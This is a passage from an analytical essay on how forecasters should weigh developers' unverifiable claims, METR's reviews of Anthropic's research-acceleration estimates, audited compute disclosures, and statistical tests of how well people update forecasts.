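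The wording of the question matters as much as the curve. If Anthropic puts an estimate of its acceleration in a system card on 20 December, readers will disagree about whether the analysis has appeared. A forecaster who decides in November whether such an estimate counts will know what the 59% refers to.

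## Unverified claims and outside checks

The corrections for selection and delay assume that what a developer publishes is true. Outsiders usually can't confirm that, so a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the developer would be to make the same claim if it were false.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offer a simple model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). With probability r, the source tracks the truth, so it makes the claim if the claim is true and doesn't make it if the claim is false. Otherwise, it makes the claim with probability a, whatever the truth is. The likelihood ratio is:

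likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [(1 − r)a]

Suppose a developer claims that AI has made its research much faster, and a forecaster had thought this 30% likely. The forecaster thinks the developer is reliable with probability 0.6, and that an unreliable developer would make the claim with probability 0.7, whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.28, or 3.1, which raises the forecast to 57%. Even if an unreliable developer were certain to make the claim, the ratio would still be 2.5, because the developer might be reliable.

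When a developer repeats a claim, the repetition adds little evidence. An unreliable developer that has made a claim once will probably stick to it, in which case the repetition leaves the forecast at 57%. If such a developer decided anew each time whether to make the claim, a second statement would raise the forecast to 64%. Multiplying the odds by 3.1 twice would give 81%, but that is right only for two independent sources, and ten newspapers quoting the same company post count as one source.

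### Cheap talk and liability

A claim can be informative even if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel showed why in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a developer's pace lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants readers to overestimate it by 0.1. If readers believed exact numbers, the developer would inflate them, so readers would stop believing them.

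A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the developer says "slow" when its pace is below 0.3 and "fast" when it is above. Readers then estimate 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants readers to estimate 0.4, which is 0.1 above its true pace and equally far from both estimates, so no developer gains by using the wrong word. If the developer wanted readers to overestimate its pace by 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing from its words. With a bias of only 0.02, it could credibly distinguish five levels. A forecaster should therefore treat an unverifiable figure such as "1.7 times" as a rough category, and a rougher one when the developer has more to gain from what readers believe.

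Liability for false statements makes claims more informative by lowering a. If the threat of a lawsuit cut a from 0.7 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio would rise to 6 and the forecast to 72%. US securities law makes a company liable to investors for materially misleading statements or omissions in a prospectus.

Shareholders sue over risks that a company played down, but rarely over risks that it exaggerated, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent exaggerated warnings. Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A warning in such a list is weaker evidence than a revenue figure in the same document.

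### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

Anthropic argued in its February Risk Report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed when it reviewed the report in May, but it judged the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

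METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it. METR asked for larger surveys with finer answer options, and for other evidence that could give earlier warning.

In this review, METR confirmed the February report's conclusion but found that the survey results would look much the same whether the risk was high or low. A forecaster could easily miss the second finding and read the review as confirming the whole report. Because the survey's likelihood ratio was close to 1, a forecaster who had updated on it should have undone most of that update and then updated on METR's tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic hadn't published, so readers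 couldn't see much of the remaining evidence.

The August report concerned a more measurable claim. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

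METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording matched Anthropic's private best guess, so it wasn't false. But "not yet a factor of 2" covers both 1.3 and 1.97, and readers couldn't tell which was closer.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

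METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The evaluators worked from records and did not try the unreleased models.

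The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three of the models were unreleased and finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

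METR's overall judgement is broader than this calculation. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa explains that the separate 1.5 to 2.8 interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

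The factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The 1.9 is a better starting point for forecasting Anthropic's next model, but a factor closer to 1.4 is better for forecasting the best model from any company.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord that leads to the same number. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he thinks the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

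Scores from later models can help show whether a gain was a one-off jump or a lasting change of pace. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 last year. If 9 of those points were a one-off jump, it will be up 24 points eighteen months after the start of last year. If its pace has really risen 1.9 times, it will be up 28.5. The unreleased models METR assessed made a lasting change look more plausible, though three models over a few months aren't enough to settle the question. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that Anthropic had redacted METR's main reason for its conclusion and left only the scores.

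METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR also reported informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had given about half that figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

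Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar number by working backwards from METR's result. Capabilities improve through training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the uplift needed today at roughly 10 times.

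The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra says substantially higher or lower values are plausible, and her calculation assumes AI caused the acceleration. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift by a factor of 1.4, as the developers in METR's early trial did, the 12 becomes 8.6, which would also fit. A poll result of 6 might have seemed to fit too.

### The estimates in order

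The table follows a hypothetical forecaster outside Anthropic who received the public estimates one at a time. The forecaster started in July with an estimate that AI made research 1.4 times as fast, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in logs. On 8 July, Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's code figures that coding agents alone made its researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that each line of code was as useful as before. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, an uplift of 2 would make research about 1.5 times as fast. The starting estimate is a little lower because Kwa's assumption may be too generous. The right-hand column is a calculation, not anyone's published forecast.

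| Date in 2026 | Public statement | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July | Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| 14 August | Risk Report: significantly faster, but not twice as fast | 1.5 |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card: at least 1.5 | 1.7 |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card: about 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Week of 2 November | Prospectus: Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold | 1.7 |
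| 5 November | METR's benchmark estimate: 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 November | METR's overall judgement: about 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus: threshold met, based on expectations | 1.9 |

In August the forecaster takes "significantly faster" to mean at least 1.2 and rules out values above 2, which leaves a median of 1.5. If Anthropic had instead published 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the gain would have been 0.69 and the estimate would have risen to 1.8. Outsiders could have reached that estimate twelve weeks before METR's assessment came out.

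The Opus card raises the lower limit to 1.5. The forecaster keeps the upper limit of 2 because Anthropic had not yet declared its threshold met. The middle of this narrower range is about 1.7, so the forecaster learns almost nothing new from the Haiku card.

The prospectus warning adds little because it is a risk factor and because the threshold involves more than an acceleration of 2. Cotra explains that Anthropic compares its observed or expected pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration. A company could therefore expect to meet the threshold soon whether its current pace is 1.6 or 1.9.

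METR's benchmark estimate should replace the figure in the Haiku card, because it uses the same kind of score data and includes newer models. The forecaster also drops the upper limit of 2, since METR found that the August wording had understated the acceleration. The forecaster then starts again from 1.4 and gives METR's 1.9 a standard deviation of 0.16, which matches its confidence interval. The result is 1.8. Using a standard deviation of 0.25 instead, to allow for METR's alternative assumptions, gives 1.7, the same as before the report.

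On this calculation, a careful reader of Anthropic's system cards should have revised their estimate very little after seeing METR's published benchmark figure. Some forecasters had expected a factor of 1.2 and should have revised theirs much more. The remaining increase, from 1.8 to 1.9, depends on evidence that no outsider has seen.

### Relying on redacted evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic's redactions include intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks.

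In the statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish gave a safety reason for the redactions as well as the commercial one. He said that helping rivals go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called the redactions a trade-off, thought the company had made the right call and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

When the evidence is visible, a reader can work out their own likelihood ratio. When it isn't, the reader has to decide how far to trust the person who saw it. A simple way to do this is to average two estimates:

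new estimate = t × evaluator's estimate + (1 − t) × own estimate from public evidence

Here t is the reader's trust that the evaluator judged the hidden evidence well. A forecaster at 1.8 who sets t to 0.7 for METR's estimate of 2 ends up at about 1.9, the figure in the table. This is better than applying the usual gain to METR's estimate as if it were another measurement. METR had already combined the hidden evidence with its own initial doubts, so shrinking its estimate to reflect the reader's doubts as well would count scepticism twice.

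Trust matters more where the public evidence is thin. A reader who would otherwise guess that AI caused 50% of the acceleration should raise that estimate to 71% with a trust of 0.7, or to 59% with a trust of 0.3. The same difference in trust changes the estimate of the acceleration's size by less than 0.1.

Several facts about METR should raise t. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its methods and conclusions. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its findings are unlikely to be the result of confirmation bias. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously.

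Other facts should lower confidence in METR's review. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and turned down a few of its data requests. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The evaluators also disagreed with one another, and their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more.

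Anthropic's redactions matter less than omissions in an ordinary selective report, because Anthropic could not redact METR's conclusion. If the redacted material had pointed to slow progress, METR could still have written that progress was slow. The remaining risk is that METR misread evidence that an outside expert would have read differently. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

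Once Anthropic releases the internal models, or others of the same generation, outsiders can check part of the assessment by scoring them on Epoch's index and seeing whether the scores follow the steeper line. A forecaster can write down now what those scores should be if METR is right.

### AI or computing power?

Rodriguez also reports an outside check by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to compare Anthropic with other companies. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. The comparison supports the claim that progress is faster but doesn't explain why.

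METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. If it grew unusually fast, researchers could have tested more ideas without any help from AI. That growth could explain more than half of the acceleration only if METR's 80% figure for AI were far too high.

Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, near the middle of Cotra's range, and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for computing power is right. For compute to account for half of the speedup, measured in logs, Anthropic would need roughly 2.8 times as much research compute as its old growth trend would have given it.

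Public spending figures suggest a smaller excess. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. The trend of fourfold growth a year would have brought it to $6 billion. If research's share of this spending and the price of compute stayed constant, research compute was 1.7 times its trend level, which would explain about a quarter of the acceleration.

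Even a quarter may be too much. Revenue grew by a factor of 3.6 between the same two quarters, so much of the new compute probably went to customers. Rental prices also rose in 2026, and the acceleration began around October 2025, before this surge in spending. But Anthropic hasn't published monthly figures for its research compute, and the objection would be much stronger if the company moved a larger share of its chips to research in late 2025.

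The cause of the acceleration matters for forecasts beyond this year. Acceleration from extra chips lasts only as long as the company can keep buying chips faster than before. If AI caused the acceleration, each better model could speed up work on the next. A forecaster who accepts the 1.9 but doubts the 80% should therefore barely change the estimate for 2026 but lower the one for 2027.

### How a check changes the weight of other reports

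An outside check also helps the forecaster judge how reliable the developer is. In the opening example, the forecaster put the developer's reliability at 60%. When the developer makes a claim that the forecaster thought only 30% likely, that estimate should fall to 39%, because an unreliable developer makes such claims readily and a reliable one makes them only when they are true. If an outsider proves the claim true, the estimate rises to 68%, and the developer's next claim would have a likelihood ratio of 4.1 instead of 3.1.

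If an outsider proves the claim false, the model sets the company's reliability to zero, which is too harsh for a real company. Anthropic, for example, may be very accurate about its revenue but vague about its acceleration, so keeping a separate record for each kind of claim makes more sense.

METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research was low. In February's case, it agreed after weighing evidence from outside the report. But in November, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A forecaster can therefore give somewhat more weight to Anthropic's next statement that risk is low, while treating its statements about thresholds with more caution.

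The August check suggests that vague wording in the public report leads readers to underestimate acceleration. A reader of that report would have estimated about 1.5, but the private version gave 1.97, which is higher by a factor of 1.3. Because this is a single case, it justifies only a partial correction. With a gain of 0.5, the forecaster would raise estimates based on similarly vague statements by about 15%.

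This correction should not extend to the Haiku card's 1.7. The card gave a number, and METR's 1.9 differs from it because of newer models. Once the estimate includes METR's figure, raising 1.7 by 15% would correct for those models twice.

Outside checks can also improve reports before anyone checks them. If Anthropic expects evaluators to compare its public and private wording every time, an unhelpfully vague sentence becomes more embarrassing. The effect should be strongest for claims that evaluators are certain to see and weaker for claims they might never ask about.

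### Accounts against earlier run rates

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, allows a much cleaner check than any of METR's checks. It made the company's accounts public for the first time. Before then, outsiders mostly had run rates from the company or unnamed sources.

If the company reported its run rates honestly, the revenue they imply should roughly match its recorded revenue. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* gives run rates of $1.4 billion in March 2025, $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July. The run rate at the end of the year was about $9 billion. The calculation below treats the first three figures as mid-month values and assumes steady growth between each pair of figures, with an average run rate of $1.2 billion before mid-March. The 2026 rows use the run rates from the earlier Kalman filter table.

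| Period | Revenue implied by run rates ($ billion) | Recorded revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.2 | 4.59 | +9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.9 | 4.73 | +21% |
| Second quarter | 10.5 | 11.56 | +10% |
| Third quarter | 16.5 | 16.96 | +3% |

The first-quarter figure comes from Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026), and the annual figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. In every period, Anthropic recorded more revenue than its run rates implied, so someone who had discounted those rates as a sales pitch would have been wrong each time.

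The pattern also fits what outsiders know about how Anthropic calculates a run rate. The measure uses the previous four weeks of sales, so it lags when sales are growing quickly, and the gap was largest in the quarter with the fastest growth. Several of the figures were also lower bounds. A forecaster can now give Anthropic's revenue statements a smaller report variance. However, auditors had checked only the annual figure in the table, and this record provides no evidence about other developers' run rates.

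The prospectus also disclosed details about revenue that the run rates did not show. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. At 6%, that is about $2 billion of the $33.24 billion recorded in the first nine months. The sales were real, but someone forecasting long-term demand might want to exclude some of them because the company is trying to stop such sales.

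Operating figures in a prospectus need more care than the accounts. Anthropic stated that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June it had reported that code output per contributor in the second quarter was 8 times its 2021 to 2024 level. Together, the figures would mean that code output per person grew more than fivefold in one quarter.

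A rise in code output from 8 times the old level in the second quarter to 45 times in the third is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures for who writes the code. The company says Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May and 90% of contributions in September. People would then have written at most 1.6 times the old output in the second quarter (20% of 8) but 4.5 times in the third (10% of 45). It seems unlikely that people nearly tripled the code they wrote themselves while handing more of the job to AI. Anthropic probably counted different things in the 8-fold and 45-fold figures, and a forecaster should not join them into one series just because the second appeared in a legal filing.

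### Audited disclosures of computing power

METR originally planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's published safety share of 6% to 12% is therefore still based on one week in July and the company's own classification.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a regular version of such a check in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each developer would log every use of its chips, including who ran it, on which hardware and for how long. AI systems and people would then sort the uses into categories, and the developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the totals.

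Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This would give companies much less freedom in classifying mixed work. They admit that many cases would still be difficult to classify, so each report would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute had actually gone to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the description.

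Each report would also explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false reporting, beginning with the safety frameworks required by SB 53 and moving as soon as possible to financial filings or direct regulation. They expect executives who face liability to check the numbers more carefully.

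They argue that their basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to misreport. No developer has yet tried the proposed system, so forecasters should treat the 6% as a design target until an auditor has measured the error in practice.

If the claim is right and the 6% refers to a company's total compute, the reports would be precise enough to answer some questions but not others. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one, a 46-point difference that would be clear despite a 6-point error. The example gives 4% to other research, which includes safety work. With a 6-point error, that share could be anywhere from zero to 10%, so a reader could not tell whether the company had doubled its safety research or stopped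 it.

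## How well forecasters update, and how to test it

Real forecasters don't follow these formulas exactly. Researchers have measured how people depart from them, mostly in geopolitics, share prices and economic surveys.

### Tournaments, share prices and economic surveys

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied a four-year tournament with over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate participants made frequent, small revisions, while the least accurate tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large revisions. Frequent updaters looked at more information. People who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better. Someone who starts near the truth needs only small revisions, so a forecaster can't become more accurate just by making every revision smaller.

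Investors are slow to absorb company earnings news. In *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, Bernard and Thomas (1989) sorted about 85,000 quarterly earnings announcements from 1974 to 1986 by the size of the surprise. Over the next 60 trading days, shares in the tenth of companies with the best surprises outperformed shares in the tenth with the worst by about 4.2%, after adjusting for ordinary returns. If investors had absorbed the news on the day, the average gap would have been close to zero. In a follow-up paper, they found that prices tended to move the same way again when the company next reported, which suggests that investors had not expected one good quarter to follow another.

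Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested surveys of economists by asking whether revisions predict later errors:

error = constant + b × revision

The error is the outcome minus the revised forecast. If forecasters use all the available information, b is zero. For average forecasts of US inflation over the coming year, b was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by 1 percentage point, the outcome tended to be another 1.2 points above the revised forecast, so the average had moved less than half as far as it should have.

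Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the same regression on individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*. For most of the economic series they studied, b was negative, meaning that individuals revised their forecasts too far, although the average forecast still moved too little.

Both results can hold because each person sees different evidence. Suppose inflation turns out to be x higher than everyone expected, and each forecaster sees x plus a personal error that varies as much as x does. The correct gain is 0.5, but everyone uses 0.7. The personal errors cancel in the average forecast, which rises by 0.7x and is still 0.3x too low, so b is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Each individual's revision also includes 0.7 of their own error. The largest revisions therefore tend to come from people whose evidence was misleading, and b for individuals is −0.29.

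AI forecasters mostly read the same few reports, and averaging their forecasts doesn't cancel the errors they share. If everyone in the example had seen the same evidence, b for the average would also have been −0.29. Averaging many AI forecasts therefore protects less against overreaction than averaging many inflation forecasts.

### How AI forecasters moved before November

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One result can't prove that these forecasters were badly calibrated, but it gave them good reason to update substantially.

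The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its revisions and the reasons for them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The group made a larger change in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecasts for an "automated coder" earlier. This is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was METR's time horizons. Both had thought these doubled every 5.5 months, and now estimated 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

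After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one. On a steady trend, this threefold cut brings the milestone forward by 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. About a third of his revision therefore came from a new judgement about what the milestone requires, and forecasters should record such judgements separately from new data.

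In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on uplift and revenue, but the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. A new evaluation of AI systems' "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, led Lifland to raise his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale for how fast this ability improves. Kokotajlo had already estimated 3 and did not change it. A reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out in a comment that Kokotajlo's probability that AI will be able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

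Ryan Greenblatt has revised his forecasts in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that progress had fallen short of the very fast pace he had thought possible that year. In 2026, he went from expecting progress to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be faster, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected time horizons on easy-to-check programming tasks to be 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but found they were about 20 times as long.

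### Reactions to METR's November report

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra called this the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. The table shows how much some other forecasters updated.

| Forecaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | Speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 | Large update towards superintelligence within one to two years |
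| Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher around 2030 | Around 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 50% chance of one before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| thezvi | Had already made his major updates | A little under 50% for one in 2027 |
| Ramez Naam | Thought rapid forecasts far too high | Same view |

A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's report as the biggest reason they changed their timelines. They calculated that the report implied a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. Even in the group's most aggressive model from less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

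To update the model, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress about 1.7 times by November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation and gave a median of February 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later. The method depends on a small set of unusual simulations from a model that the group now thinks was wrong, though it hasn't settled why. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

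In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated two questions that others had combined. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The second claim requires a loop in which better models do more research labour, the extra labour produces more total research, and that research produces better models. Davidson thought the evidence greatly strengthened the first link but only slightly strengthened the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. In a revised version six days later, he added that his update on timelines took METR's report at face value.

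Others accepted that Anthropic had sped up but doubted the explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index had also begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic may have had the same one-off speed-up a year later. If so, its scores should now rise at a constant rate, as OpenAI's did, whereas a feedback loop should make them rise faster and faster.

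dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's published scores also fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This would leave a real acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's.

Naam kept to his view that AI performance on real work lags far behind benchmarks. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the rapid forecasts implied. He notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks at Anthropic, so it and Naam's finding could both be right.

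A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that METR's report "is missing too much". This is a reason to update less on the report, but not to ignore it, because METR could still publish its conclusions.

### Does a large update show an earlier mistake?

thezvi, the pen name of Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that it does. But even a forecaster with a reasonable estimate has to move a long way when strong evidence arrives.

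Greenblatt's case shows the difference between a bad forecast and a bad update. In a piece Redwood Research published in April, he wrote that evidence that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast would cut his median for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3. He had also guessed that a fivefold speed-up of researchers would double overall progress. If AI caused most of the doubling METR found, his condition was roughly met. His forecast of the speed-up was wrong, and Rodriguez reports that he agrees, but his large move in November followed the rule he had set in April.

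A surprise is some evidence of a mistake if the forecaster had thought it very unlikely. Suppose a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance occurs about 4% of the time if the model is sound and 20% of the time if it is flawed. A forecaster who had thought the model 30% likely to be flawed should raise that to 68% after seeing such a result. The AI Futures group reached a similar conclusion when it began looking for faults in its model.

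thezvi made a better argument in his follow-up, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by asking, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" Anyone who expected a large speed-up should already have updated their forecast. Anthropic had also reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, so a forecaster who still estimated 1.2 until 5 November had probably ignored public evidence.

But waiting for METR was sometimes reasonable. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated it. Forecasters can also reasonably discount a developer's claims until an outsider confirms them. The AI Futures group publishes about once a quarter, so its November revision covered everything since mid-August. Some of its apparent reaction to METR may be a delayed response to the September evidence.

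A long run of moves in the same direction is more suspicious than one big move. Suppose a forecaster rises by 5 points after each of eight reports, from 20% to 60%. If a fall of the same size was equally likely each time, the chance of eight rises is 1 in 256, so the forecaster was probably updating too slowly on each report, as the investors Bernard and Thomas studied did. But if each report had a 90% chance of a small rise and a 10% chance of a fall nine times as large, as in the earlier example, the chance of eight rises in a row is 43%.

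By this standard, the AI Futures record is not very suspicious. Its forecast dates moved earlier in April, August and November, but three moves that are each equally likely to go either way will all go the same way a quarter of the time. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had also moved later, from 2027 to 2028, while the group was writing its scenario. And the expected-posterior rule holds for probabilities and averages, but not always for medians.

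The size of the latest move is more striking. If Kokotajlo went from 23% to 65%, the top of the group's new range for expert-level AI before 2028, his movement was 0.42², or about 0.18. Someone who starts at 23% should expect about that much total movement before the question is settled. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes move that much in one update, but shouldn't do so often.

### Three tests of a personal record

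The invented record below covers six quarterly reports. Before each report, the forecaster predicts a figure. Afterwards, the forecaster revises the number of points they expect the developer's models to gain on a capabilities index in the next quarter, and the probability that progress is accelerating, which started at 30%.

| Report | Predicted figure, with standard deviation | Reported figure | Revision (points) | Later error (points) | Probability afterwards |
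|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 ± 5 | 38 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 40% |
| 2 | 42 ± 5 | 44 | +0.5 | 0 | 45% |
| 3 | 48 ± 5 | 41 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 40% |
| 4 | 46 ± 6 | 58 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 55% |
| 5 | 62 ± 6 | 55 | −1.0 | 0 | 45% |
| 6 | 60 ± 6 | 60 | 0 | +0.5 | 45% |

**Regress errors on revisions.** This is Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test applied to one person:

b = sum of (revision − average revision) × (error − average error) ÷ sum of (revision − average revision)²

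Here b is 1.625 ÷ 4.375, or 0.37. A positive b means the forecaster moved too little, so these revisions should have been about 37% larger. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.95, so the result is consistent with slight overreaction, with good updating, and with moving only half as far as the evidence justified.

The test also needs an outcome that doesn't share the report's errors. If the forecaster checks a developer's figure against the same developer's next figure, a constant exaggeration will stay hidden.

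**Compare movement with the reduction in uncertainty.** Add up the squared changes in the probability, then subtract the fall in p(1 − p) from start to finish:

excess movement = sum of (new − old)² − [p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end]

The squared changes add up to 0.0475. Uncertainty rose by 0.0375, from 0.21 to 0.2475, so excess movement is 0.0475 + 0.0375 = 0.085. A positive value suggests overreaction, which contradicts the first test. But any forecaster who moves from 30% towards 50% will have positive excess movement, even if every step was correct. The measure averages to zero only over many questions, including those that moved towards 0% or 100%.

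**Score the forecasts of the reports themselves.** Divide each surprise by the standard deviation the forecaster gave in advance:

z = (reported figure − predicted figure) ÷ standard deviation

The average of z should be near 0 and the average of z² near 1. In this record they are 0.24 and 1.67. The square root of 1.67 is 1.29, so the forecaster's standard deviations should perhaps have been 29% larger. If the standard deviations had been right and the errors followed a bell curve, an average z² at least this high would still occur about 12% of the time. This test can be applied as soon as each report arrives, but it measures only how well the forecaster predicts reports. That is a limitation because someone can predict a developer's figures perfectly and still misunderstand what they imply about progress.

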